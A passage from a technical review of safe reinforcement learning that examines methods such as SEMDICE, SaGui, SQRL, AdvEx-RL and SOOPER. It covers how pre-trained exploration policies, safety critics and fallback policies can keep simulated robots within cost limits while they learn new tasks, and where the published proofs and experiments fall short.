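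SEMDICE is an algorithm that uses old data without this error. It searches for an occupancy measure directly, and the policy follows from the result. Among all occupancy measures that the environment allows, it looks for the one with the highest state entropy, minus a penalty for departing too far from the data. This is a convex problem, and Lee and colleagues convert it into a single minimization over two functions of the state, which neural networks represent. The solution is a ratio for each state and action,

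$$w(s,a) = \frac{\lambda^*(s,a)}{\lambda^D(s,a)} ,$$

where $\lambda^D$ is the share of the pair in the stored data and $\lambda^*$ its share under the best policy. The agent then learns a policy that favours actions with a high ratio. The practical version uses an approximation that is exact only if the environment has no randomness.

In 100 randomly generated environments with 20 states and four actions, SEMDICE was the only method that reached the highest possible state entropy from stored data. A method that used only new episodes could also reach it with a carefully chosen learning rate, but needed 100 times as many samples. In URLB, whose robots have continuous states, SEMDICE reached the highest entropy of any method with two of the three robots and nearly the highest with the third. It also made later tasks easier to learn than the other entropy methods did, but CIC, a method that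 learns skills, did better.

Lee and colleagues also report that MEPOL failed to converge in MountainCar. But they stopped training after 200,000 steps, whereas Mutti and colleagues had trained it for about 5 million, so the failure to converge shows only that MEPOL is slow.

SEMDICE would be attractive for safe pre-training because an agent that reuses its data needs fewer new episodes and so has fewer opportunities for accidents. But its optimization problem contains no cost limit. In principle, one would be easy to add, since the expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure and the limit would require only one more multiplier. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm of the same family that handles constraints when there is a task reward, but they do not combine it with state entropy. Their experiments therefore show more efficient exploration but do not test whether the agent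 would stay within a cost limit.

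## Simulation experiments: using the pre-trained policy to learn a task

A safe exploration policy covers the room without heading for any particular place, so it cannot do a task by itself. Yang and colleagues found that continuing to train it with the task reward did not keep the robot safe. They proposed SaGui, short for *safe guide*, which leaves this policy, the guide, unchanged and trains a separate student for the task. The student earns a reward for acting as the guide would, and the guide controls the robot part of the time.

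### Training the guide and the student

Yang and colleagues train the guide with SAC-Lagrangian and add a reward for displacement, the distance the robot moves in one step, to its policy entropy objective. A robot that drives in a circle at full speed earns as much of this reward as one that crosses the room. They acknowledge that the reward does not explicitly promote exploration, but found that longer steps and random actions together made the robot explore much more widely.

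The guide trains in an environment without goals, and its input contains only the readings that matter for safety. The student also needs to detect the goal. In the target task, a mapping $\Xi$ removes the goal readings from the state $s$ and passes the rest, $\Xi(s)$, to the guide. More training could not teach the guide to reach a goal, because its input contains no information about where the goal is.

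Let $\pi^G$ be the guide and $\pi^S$ the student. At each step, the student's reward is

$$r_t + \omega\ln\frac{\pi^G(a_t\mid\Xi(s_t))}{\pi^S(a_t\mid s_t)} - \alpha\ln\pi^S(a_t\mid s_t) .$$

The first term is the task reward. The second pulls the student towards the guide. Its average over the student's actions is $-\omega$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and negative otherwise. The third term rewards policy entropy, and the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the entropy above a chosen minimum. Collecting the logarithms gives

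$$r_t + \omega\ln\pi^G(a_t\mid\Xi(s_t)) - (\alpha+\omega)\ln\pi^S(a_t\mid s_t) ,$$

so the student earns a bonus for actions that the guide would probably take.

Yang and colleagues weight the reward for imitating the guide by the safety weight $\omega$. When the student exceeds the limit, $\omega$ rises, so both imitating the guide and avoiding costs matter more. Once the student is within the limit, $\omega$ falls and the task reward dominates. Suppose that, close to a hazard, the guide is 100 times as likely to turn away as to drive on. With $\omega = 0.5$, the student's imitation reward is $0.5\ln 100 \approx 2.3$ higher for turning away than for driving on. With $\omega = 0.01$, the difference is about 0.05.

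The algorithm evaluates the student with a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the future cost of an action if the student makes all later decisions. The pull can therefore stay strong even while the guide keeps the actual costs low.

### Who controls the robot

An untrained student acts almost at random, and the pull towards the guide takes time to have an effect. SaGui therefore lets the guide choose some of the actions. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of dividing control between the guide and the student.

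With *linear decay*, the guide chooses every action at first, and its share falls at a constant rate during training. Early on, the algorithm randomly picks which policy acts at every step, and later it increasingly picks once per episode. If both shifts run over the whole of training, then halfway through, the student alone controls about a quarter of the episodes, the guide alone controls another quarter, and the two alternate within the rest. The schedule does not depend on how well the student drives.

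With the *control switch*, the student starts every episode and keeps control until it incurs a cost. The guide then takes over for the rest of the episode. The algorithm stores the guide's steps and the student's steps separately and draws three quarters of its training data from the student's.

In either case, some of the student's data come from actions that the guide chose. Learning from another policy's data can make the predictions of a neural network diverge, especially when the network learns from its own later predictions, as critics do. To counter this, SaGui gives each step a weight in training,

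$$I(s,a) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\pi^S(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},\ 0.1\right),\ 2\right),$$

where $\pi_b$ is whichever policy chose the action. If the student chose it, the weight is 1. If the guide chose an action that the student would be 20 times less likely to take, the ratio is 0.05 and the clipping raises it to 0.1. Without clipping, a few steps with very large ratios could dominate an update.

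The weight corrects only for the choice of action, not for the guide leading the robot to places the student would not have gone. In the published pseudo-code, the agent computes each weight when it records the step and never updates it, so the weight becomes outdated as the student changes.

### What the transfer theorem covers

Yang and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task. Both tasks must have the same actions, the source task's cost limit must be no looser than the target's ($d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}}$), and the mapping $\Xi$ must preserve costs. This last condition means that if two target states map to the same source state, each action must lead to the same expected future cost from both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

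This last assumption is stricter than the proof requires, and Safety Gym's Goal task does not satisfy it as stated. If two states differ only in the goal's position, a policy that drives straight at the goal may meet a hazard in one state but not in the other, so its future costs can differ. However, the proof uses the assumption only for policies that ignore the goal, such as the guide. For these policies, the assumption holds if the goal affects neither the costs nor the robot's movements.

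It fails in the Button task, where the costs depend on the goal. A mapping that removed all information about the lit button would merge states where a movement is harmless with states where the same movement incurs a cost. A guide for this task therefore has to detect which button is lit.

Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the guide. A lemma shows that this cost is the same in both tasks. Its proof imagines a robot that spends $k$ steps in the source task and then moves to the target task, and shows by induction that the expected cost does not depend on $k$. The theorem follows in one line:

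$$Q^c_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q^c_{\text{source}}(\Xi(s),a) \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}} .$$

The first inequality is too strong because it requires the limit to hold for every state and action, whereas safety in expectation limits only the average over the starting states. Suppose the limit is 25 and the guide's expected cost is 5 when it starts on open floor and 40 when it starts between hazards. If both starts are equally likely, the average is 22.5 and the guide is safe by definition, but the inequality is false for the second start.

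The conclusion is still correct for a guide that controls the robot from the start of each episode. The lemma shows that the two expected costs are equal for each starting state, so their averages are also equal if the source and target episodes start from matching states. The average cost in the target task is then at most $d_{\text{source}}$.

The control switch needs the stronger bound. The first cost in an episode comes from an action by the student, and $Q^c$ for that state and action includes this cost and all later costs under the guide. If $Q^c$ were within the limit everywhere, the cost from the switch onwards would be too. But an average over starting states doesn't bound the cost from the state in which the student hands over the robot. A student could drive into a narrow space between hazards that the guide always avoids, and the guide might need 60 unsafe steps to get out.

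Yang and colleagues address this by training the guide to keep $Q^c$ within the limit on the states it stored during its own training. They conclude that the limit basically holds even if the guide starts from an unsafe state. The stored states include some from the middle of an episode, so this is a broader test than one based on starting states. But the test still averages over states, and the student may bring the robot to states that are rare or missing in the guide's data.

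The theorem also limits discounted cost, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a developer who wants a total cost of at most 25 over 1,000 steps would have to set the limit at about 2.5.

Even a perfect guide could not prevent the first cost, because that cost triggers the switch. One cost is acceptable when it means a single step inside a painted circle and the limit allows 25 of them, but this method would be useless for a robot that must never hit a person. Such a robot would have to switch control when a collision becomes likely, which requires predicting danger. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the switch with mechanisms that recover from danger or block unsafe actions, but they did not test this.

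### Measuring the benefit of a guide

A guide can help the student be safe earlier or learn the task faster. Yang and colleagues adapt four measures from research on transfer learning, in which an agent uses knowledge from one task to learn another. Each measure compares an agent that has this knowledge with one that learns from scratch.

The *safety jump-start* is how much closer to the cost limit an agent with a guide is in its first episodes than an agent without one. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent without a guide begins with an average cost of 80. If the guide reduces this to 30, the safety jump-start is 50. If the guide reduces it to 15, the jump-start is 55, because reductions below the limit don't count. The difference in *time to safety* is how many fewer steps the agent with a guide takes to bring its cost within the limit.

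The other two measures concern the task. The *return jump-start* is the improvement in return at the beginning, and the difference in *time to optimum* is how many fewer steps the agent needs to reach its best performance. Yang and colleagues apply these only to agents that stay within the cost limit, since an agent could otherwise seem to learn faster by taking risks.

None of the four measures counts the steps or violations from the guide's own training in the source task. Yang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the source task is a controlled environment and that one guide could be used for many tasks. If training a guide took a million steps and saved 200,000 in each task, the savings would equal the training steps after five tasks. With only one task, training the guide would take more steps than it saved, although moving the violations into a simulator could still be worthwhile.

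### Results in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three custom Safety Gym environments, each with a random starting position for the robot. They ran each method ten times, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | What to avoid | What else changes between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Nothing | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal's position | 8 |
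| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | The positions of the goal and all obstacles | 25 |

Two of the competing methods, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, learned from scratch. CPO is a constrained algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Two others used the same algorithms but were first pre-trained with the displacement reward in place of the task reward. Their pre-training environment included the goal readings, so their networks had the right inputs for the task.

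The last competitor, EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), uses an expert policy as a demonstrator and as a guard that can intervene. Yang and colleagues adapted it so that the expert took over after an unsafe action and kept control until the episode ended. The expert had already learned the target task, which gave EGPO a large advantage over SaGui's guide.

The table reports safety during training separately from the quality of the final policy. In SaGui and EGPO, the guide or the expert also acts during training, but the final policy acts alone.

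| Method | Within the limit throughout training | Safe and effective final policy in all three environments |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian and CPO from scratch | No | No |
| SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, pre-trained | No | No |
| EGPO | Yes | No |
| SaGui with linear decay | No | No |
| SaGui with control switch | Yes | Yes |

The methods that learned from scratch exceeded the limit at first in all three environments. They eventually learned safe policies in the static and semi-dynamic environments, but not in the dynamic one. For CPO, the algorithm itself may be partly responsible. Yang notes in his thesis that Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's poor safety in Safety Gym on errors in its networks' predictions and on the limited number of episodes used for each update.

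EGPO's expert earned high returns from the beginning, and SaGui with the control switch soon did about as well, although its guide was trained without goals. The final policies differed more, because EGPO's student remained unsafe without the expert. Yang and colleagues attribute this to EGPO learning only from demonstrations, with nothing to push the student towards a safe policy. This result applies to their adaptation of EGPO, which has a different safety constraint from the original.

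SaGui with linear decay failed to keep training safe in the semi-dynamic and dynamic environments. Its schedule gives the student more control whether or not the student is ready. Yang and colleagues also point out that the student contributes few samples early in training, which may explain the weaker final policies.

Like CEM's curves, these results are averages over ten runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. The experiment is strong evidence that the control switch greatly reduces violations, but it does not show that every policy was safe.

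The researchers also ran the student alone for 100 test episodes after each epoch to measure its own performance. These tests are harmless in a simulator and do not count as training. On a real robot, the same tests would expose people to the untrained student, which the guide is supposed to protect them from. A developer would need another way to decide when the student can do without the guide, such as watching how often it triggers the switch.

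### Which parts of SaGui matter

Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SaGui in the static environment. When the student chose all the actions, its final policy was safe and about as good as SaGui's, but the agent exceeded the limit early in training. When the guide chose all the actions, training stayed safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy, possibly because it never experienced the consequences of its own mistakes.

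They then varied the strength of the pull towards the guide. With a fixed weight or one that declined on a schedule, training was as safe as with the safety weight, but the student learned the task more slowly. A guide trained on policy entropy alone, which had explored less of the room, also kept training safe but slowed the student's learning.

In this environment, safety during training depended on which policy controlled the robot, while the pull and the guide's coverage mainly affected the speed of learning. The pull acts on the student's future updates, so it cannot stop an action the student is about to take.

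However, these comparisons used one fixed hazard, which is an easy test. Yang and colleagues did not repeat them in the dynamic environment, where handing over control in an awkward place is more likely. They also did not test the control switch without the pull, or the effect of the importance weights. EGPO provides an indirect comparison for the pull, but it differs from SaGui in several other ways.

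### Why pre-trained weights may not help

The pre-trained versions of SAC-Lagrangian and CPO started with policies trained to be safe, yet they were no safer than the versions that learned from scratch. Pre-training also tended to make the final policies worse, although it greatly improved CPO's final policy in the static environment. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents find it hard to adapt when the reward changes. They cite earlier work on the difficulties caused by an agent meeting new kinds of episodes as its policy changes.

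SAC-Lagrangian probably loses its safe start in several steps. Its pre-trained reward critic predicts displacement, so it gives high values to driving fast in any direction. When the task reward arrives, these predictions are wrong, and the first updates change the policy based on them. The robot would then go to places it seldom visited before, where the safety critic has little data. The safety weight rises only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit, and by then the updates would have overwritten the safe policy. Yang and colleagues observed that the difficulty was most evident for SAC-Lagrangian with a pre-trained reward critic, but they did not trace the other steps.

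Other experiments show that fine-tuning a policy trained without a task can work very well when safety does not matter. Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pre-trained policies on stored data without using any task rewards. Each policy contained many skills. Their main method, HILP, represents every state $s$ as a point $\phi(s)$, such that the distance between two points equals the smallest number of steps between the states. A skill's code $w$ is a direction in this space, and its intrinsic reward is

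$$(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}w ,$$

which is high when the step from $s$ to $s'$ goes in that direction.

Fine-tuning then proceeds as follows.

1. The agent selects the skill that best suits the task. If the task has a goal, it computes the code from the goal. Otherwise it uses linear regression to find the code whose intrinsic reward is closest to the task reward on a small sample of steps.
2. If the task gives frequent rewards, the agent rescales them to the same mean and spread as the intrinsic rewards.
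3. The agent keeps the code fixed and continues to train both the policy and the value function, the network that predicts future reward. It uses the stored data together with new experience.

The table compares this method with IQL and Cal-QL, which both had the task reward during pre-training. Kim and colleagues based their learning algorithm for these tasks on IQL, while Cal-QL is designed for the transition from stored data to new experience. In one task, a four-legged robot had to reach a point in a maze. In the other, a robot arm had to do four jobs in a kitchen. The scores are out of 100 and are shown before and after fine-tuning. The names in brackets refer to different sets of stored data.

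| Task | Skills without task rewards | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze (diverse) | 22 → 54 | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 |
| Largest maze (play) | 17 → 58 | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 |
| Large maze (diverse) | 11 → 95 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 |
| Large maze (play) | 14 → 88 | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 |
| Kitchen (partial) | 48 → 75 | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 |
| Kitchen (mixed) | 48 → 74 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 |

Pre-training without the task reward beat IQL in every row and Cal-QL by a wide margin in the largest maze. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the value function, because practising many skills forces its network to distinguish between states that it could treat alike when learning a single task. In their tests, keeping the pre-trained value function mattered more than keeping the pre-trained policy, although both helped. If all the stored data came from an expert at the task, the advantage over pre-training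 with the task reward almost disappeared.

Several differences could explain why fine-tuning succeeded here and failed in Safety Gym. Yang and colleagues' agents had a single exploration policy, while Kim and colleagues' agents could start from a skill that suited the task, which worked better than starting from a random skill. Kim and colleagues also found that without rescaling the rewards, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and stayed substantially lower in tasks with frequent rewards. Safety Gym frequently rewards the agent for approaching the goal, and Yang and colleagues do not describe rescaling these rewards. Continuing to train on the stored data may also have helped, because it keeps training the networks on states that the agent no longer visits.

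The most important difference, though, is the standard of success. Kim and colleagues' environments have no costs, and an agent can fail any number of times before it improves. In the large mazes, the robot rarely reached its goal before fine-tuning, and it had a million steps to learn. A safe agent cannot use its first hundred thousand steps to recover from a bad update. So a method could earn high returns after fine-tuning and still fail Yang and colleagues' test.

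Kim and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with PEX, which keeps the pre-trained policies unchanged, adds a new policy and learns to choose between them. PEX resembles SaGui's division between guide and student, but it did worse than fine-tuning. There is little reason to preserve an imperfect policy unless there are costs, in which case an unchanged guide gives the agent a safe policy to fall back on after the student has changed.

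The Safety Gym result shows only that one simple form of fine-tuning was unsafe; pre-trained weights may still be useful for safe learning. A student could start from suitable pre-trained skills and rescaled rewards, with a separate, unchanged guide ready to take over. Neither group tested this combination.

### Guides that are too bold or too cautious

SaGui's original guide learned from the displacement reward. Yang and Spaan replaced it with a guide from CEM and tested whether a guide needs both safety and good coverage. They used their PointGoal and CarButton environments and compared four students:

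- one with a balanced guide, trained by CEM;
- one with an over-exploring guide, trained by MEPOL, which ignores costs;
- one with an over-cautious guide, trained by SAC-Lagrangian on policy entropy and cost alone;
- one that learned from scratch without a guide.

With the balanced guide, the student quickly earned high rewards and training stayed safe. The over-exploring guide also led to high rewards quickly, but training was not noticeably safer than without a guide. With the over-cautious guide, training was very safe, but the student performed worse than the one that learned from scratch.

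The comparison between the balanced and the over-cautious guide is more informative, because both could take over after a cost. It suggests a safe guide with poor coverage can be worse than no guide. When such a guide takes over, the robot probably stays near where it is for the rest of the episode, so the student sees little of the room beyond the first hazard. The pull towards the guide also discourages long journeys. In the static environment, poor coverage only slowed the student down, so excessive caution seems to do more harm when the goal is harder to find.

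Yang and Spaan switched off the rescue mechanism for the over-exploring guide because it would have handed the robot to an unsafe policy. The student with this guide therefore differed from the one with the balanced guide in both the safety of its guide and the lack of a rescue. In Yang and colleagues' earlier test, a student that chose all its own actions broke the limit early in training even though its guide was safe. The violations with the over-exploring guide may thus come largely from the missing rescue, and the test does not show how much the guide's unsafe behavior contributed.

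The over-exploring guide shows that coverage can speed up learning through the pull alone, because the student had to act for itself from the beginning and still learned quickly. In tasks where violations do no harm, a developer could use such a guide and skip training under a cost limit.

Yang and Spaan did not compare CEM's guide with one trained on the displacement reward, which takes less computation than state entropy and had already produced a useful guide in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison shows that CEM's guide is better than one trained only on policy entropy and cost, but not whether maximizing state entropy is worth the extra effort when a simple reward for movement is available.

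## Simulation experiments: other kinds of safety knowledge learned in advance

SaGui's guide takes over only after the student has incurred a cost. Intervening earlier requires predicting which actions are dangerous, which an agent can learn to do before it is given the task. The agent can also start from stored data, a policy for a related task, or a set of safe skills. Most of these methods use some kind of task reward during pre-training, so they are not strictly reward-free.

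### Predicting failure

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL, an algorithm that trains a safety critic while the agent practises an easier task. The safety signal is a label $\mathcal{I}(s)$, which is 1 if the agent has failed in state $s$ (for example, a robot has fallen over) and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The critic learns from these labels which actions lead to failure, so nobody has to work that out by hand.

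The critic estimates the chance that the robot will fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a cautious policy afterwards:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right] .$$

If the robot has already fallen, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. Training moves the critic's prediction for each step towards its prediction for the next one, a form of dynamic programming. Information about a fall therefore spreads back to the actions that led to it.

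Because of the discount factor, the value is not quite a probability. Srinivasan and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ in most experiments and blocked actions with a value above 0.1. An action that makes a fall certain $k$ steps later has a value of $0.7^k$, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven, so the critic would allow an action that makes a fall certain seven steps later. This is good enough if the robot can still recover in the remaining steps, but not if it needs longer to stop.

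The critic needs examples of unsafe actions during pre-training. If the robot never fell, every label would be 0, and the critic would learn to predict no risk anywhere. SQRL therefore uses soft actor-critic, which rewards policy entropy, to try a variety of actions. It also favours actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, since their outcomes are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting failures where they do little harm, such as in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot, or taking them from records of past accidents.

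This requirement conflicts with pre-training under a cost limit. A finished safe exploration policy makes a good guide, but it has few accidents for a critic to learn from. CEM has many accidents early in training but discards its episodes after each update. Storing those episodes to train a critic would cause no additional violations.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had to choose which policy the critic's predictions should assume. Early in pre-training, the robot acts almost at random, so a careful step can look dangerous in the data if the random actions after it cause a fall. They therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which it had blocked risky actions. However, they still had to compute the predictions as if nothing were blocked at the following step, because the untrained critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions.

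On the new task, the agent starts with the pre-trained policy and chooses each action as follows.

1. It draws several candidate actions from its policy.
2. It discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold.
3. It picks one of the rest, favouring actions that its policy considers likely.
4. If no candidate is left, it takes the least risky one.

A Lagrange multiplier also penalizes the policy for proposing risky actions, so that the critic has to block fewer of them over time.

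Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In one, a point had to reach a goal despite random disturbances, either by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a long detour. In another, a four-legged robot had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and now had to walk at 0.4. In the third, a robot hand had practised quarter turns of a cube and now had to turn it 50% further. They mainly compared SQRL with an agent that had also practised the easier task but had no safety critic.

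With SQRL, the point fell into the lava in about 1% of cases while learning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without the critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the agent without a critic became better at turning it. In Safety Gym, Yang and colleagues had found that starting from a pre-trained policy did not make learning safe. The walking experiment suggests that adding a pre-trained critic can make learning safer, although falling 5% of the time is still too often for many uses.

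The threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. With a threshold of 0.05, the point took the detour, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold on the practice task because trying different values on the new task would be unsafe.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent runs on the new task keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training data cover every state and action the agent meets later, and they state that these assumptions do not hold in their experiments. A robot that has to walk faster than before, for example, will almost certainly reach states it has never been in. The critic has to extrapolate in those states, which they list as a problem for future work.

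### Learning to fail on purpose

An agent that practises a task fails only by accident, so its critic may never learn about some dangers. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) introduces AdvEx-RL, which first trains an *adversary* to seek out failures by using the cost as its reward. This needs no task reward, so AdvEx-RL is the closest method in this section to reward-free pre-training, although the adversary's aim is the opposite of a guide's.

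The adversary has its own critic, which predicts the cost of an action if the adversary makes all later decisions. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that an episode ends at the first violation, with a cost of 1. Ignoring the policy-entropy bonus, the critic then gives an action the value $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the smallest number of further steps in which the robot could cause a violation. Blocking actions whose value is above a threshold therefore keeps the robot a minimum number of steps away from any violation.

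If the robot drives slowly past a hazard, SQRL's critic predicts little risk because a cautious policy would keep going straight, whereas the adversary's critic predicts a high cost because the robot could turn into the hazard at any moment. The adversary's critic is therefore more cautious than necessary if the robot's controls work properly, but this caution is useful if something interferes with them.

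The next step is to train a safety policy that behaves as differently from the adversary as possible, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Rahman and colleagues argue that this makes violations less likely if the adversary is optimal. But a very different policy can be just as dangerous, for example if the adversary always drives into a hazard on the left and the safety policy drives into one on the right. Rahman and colleagues recognize this, and also train the safety policy to move to states where the adversary's critic predicts a low cost.

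The safety policy starts its practice from states reached by the adversary, the task policy or random actions, so it learns to recover from dangerous situations it would not have reached by itself. SaGui's guide has no such training.

When the robot carries out its task, a shield checks each action with the adversary's critic. If the predicted cost is too high, the safety policy chooses the action instead. This could trap the robot in a loop, with the task policy steering it towards a hazard and the safety policy steering it back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes and found none.

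Their main experiment measured how well trained agents coped with interference. In three navigation environments, they replaced some of the agents' actions with random or deliberately harmful ones, or changed the physics of the simulation. They compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods, including SQRL. Without interference, the other methods were already safe. As the interference increased, most of them became much less safe, while AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%. (Rahman and colleagues describe this figure as an average in their summary and as a minimum in their results.)

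The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first violation. A robot that crashes three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%, even though none of its episodes were safe.

Rahman and colleagues also did not measure safety during training. They trained the task policy separately and used the shield only when running it. Since neither the adversary nor the safety policy depends on the task, the same shield could in principle protect a student while it learns. But it might prevent the student from reaching a goal close to a hazard, because the critic assumes that the student's later actions will all be as unsafe as possible.

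### Demonstrations from skills

A third possibility is to prepare data from which the agent can learn about both danger and success. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied a planner that needs some demonstrations in which the agent reaches the goal and others in which it violates the constraint. Engineers usually produce these demonstrations by writing controllers or recording people performing the task, which becomes laborious as tasks get harder.

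From this data, the agent learns how its actions change the state, which states violate the constraint, how far it is from the goal, and which states form a *safe set* from which it has previously reached the goal. At each step, it considers many sequences of five actions and looks for the best one that will probably end in the safe set, with a predicted chance of a violation of at most 20% at every step. The agent adds each new episode to its data and keeps learning, so the safe set can grow.

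Quessy and colleagues replaced the hand-written controllers with skills. They used State Marginal Matching, an algorithm that trains several skills with the intrinsic reward

$$r_w(s) = \ln p^*(s) - \ln\rho_w(s) + \ln p(w\mid s) - \ln p(w) .$$

Here $w$ is the skill's code, and $\rho_w(s)$ is how often that skill visits state $s$. The first term attracts the skills to states that the designer considers desirable, as given by $p^*$. The second term rewards coverage, and the last two reward skills that are easy to tell apart.

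In their experiments, $p^*$ depended on the distance to the goal. They also had to add a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for violations, because otherwise the agent got stuck against the obstacle. Although they call this data collection unsupervised, training the skills required knowing where the goal was and that the obstacle should be avoided, so this approach would not work for a robot whose task is still unknown.

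One experiment compared three sets of 200 demonstrations, half of them successful and half unsafe, in a simple environment where a point has to go around a block.

| Condition | Successful demonstrations | Unsafe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Hand-written controller | Hand-written controller |
| Semi-supervised | Policy trained on distance to the goal | Hand-written controller |
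| Unsupervised | One of four skills | All four skills, from random starting points |

The planner learned fastest from the hand-designed demonstrations. With the other two sets, it needed more episodes to reach the goal reliably. The learned policies that generated those two sets reached the goal but had trouble stopping there, so the planner started with a less precise estimate of where the goal was worth most.

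After 50 further episodes, however, the planner that had started from unsupervised data had a larger safe set and a more detailed picture of its surroundings. Quessy and colleagues conclude that diverse data also make exploration safer, because the agent has learned about more kinds of failure. This is plausible, but they compare returns and maps of what the planner had learned, not the number of violations. And a larger safe set makes an agent safer only if the additional states really are safe.

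None of the skills trained for diversity alone, without the attraction to the goal, reached the goal, so they could not supply successful demonstrations. Increasing the number of skills from 4 to 16 or 64 did not help, because training took too long. When the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, even the method with the attraction to the goal failed to learn useful behaviour in a reasonable time.

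Coverage therefore seems to help the planner learn where the obstacle is, because it provides varied examples of violations. All four skills provided useful examples when they started from random places. Coverage does not seem to help with reaching the goal, since few trajectories in a large environment happen to end at any particular goal. A developer could use reward-free exploration to collect data about danger, then obtain a few successful demonstrations in another way once the goal is known. Quessy and colleagues did not test this combination, which would reverse their semi-supervised condition.

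In earlier experiments with camera images, they found that too few demonstrations can stop the agent from learning at all. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the planner often failed to reach the goal in the block environment. Each failure made the safe set smaller, until the agent classified every movement as unsafe and stayed where it started. Their remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes the most recent 25 episodes if returns have been too low. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough, but the deleted episodes might include records of collisions that the agent should keep.

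### An existing policy as a fallback

If the developer already has a safe policy for the new task, the agent can fall back on it whenever exploration becomes too risky. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called SOOPER. The safe policy, or baseline, may come from an inaccurate simulator or from stored data. SOOPER can switch to its baseline in the middle of any episode, whereas SWEET keeps to its baseline until its model is good enough.

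The agent learns a model of the environment together with an estimate $\sigma$ of how uncertain the model is in each state. It then predicts the cost of taking an action and following the baseline $\hat{\pi}$ from then on, with a surcharge for uncertainty:

$$\hat{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(c_t + \kappa_c\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\right)\right] .$$

If the constant $\kappa_c$ is large enough, this prediction is at least as high as the real expected cost. At step $t$, the agent takes the action proposed by its new policy only if

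$$\sum_{z<t}\gamma^z c_z + \gamma^t\,\hat{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

The baseline acts if the cost so far plus the predicted future cost exceeds the limit. Suppose, ignoring the discount factor, that the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 10. If the predicted future cost is 12, the total is 22 and the robot may take the new action. If it is 18, the total is 28 and the baseline takes over.

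Unlike SaGui's student, the agent checks before each new action whether the fallback policy could still keep the cost low from the resulting state.

The new policy practises inside the model, where unsafe actions harm nobody. A practice episode ends as soon as the baseline would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the return the baseline would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to look for routes that are better than the baseline's and safe enough not to trigger it. As in ActSafe, a bonus for model uncertainty leads the agent to gather data that reduce the surcharge and so allow more actions.

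Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode of training on the new task. They also prove that the agent's total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proofs require reliable bounds on the model's error, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and a baseline that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

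In the experiments, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between several neural networks, so the guarantee is subject to the same doubt as ActSafe's. Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in simulations with the wrong physics and transferred them to five tasks with the correct physics. They recorded the highest average cost at any time during learning, which is a stricter test than the cost rate. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks and performed at least as well as any competitor that also did. In PointGoal1, where the baseline came from 2 million stored steps, SOOPER was also safe throughout and earned more reward than the competing methods.

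SOOPER was also tested on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a simulator. In five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the baseline's return, and the reported average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

SOOPER's baselines had already learned the task from its reward. Wendl and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods such as ActSafe, which first explore without a reward. They argue that this exploration wastes effort on a policy unrelated to the task and allows poor performance in the meantime. The objection is strong if the task is known but does not apply to an agent that has no task yet.

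The two approaches may also be compatible. SOOPER's safety check uses only the baseline's costs, so a reward-free guide could serve as the baseline if it is safe enough. The guide's return on the task would be low, and the agent would have much more to learn by itself. Wendl and colleagues did not test such a guide.

### Certifying the old task while learning the new one

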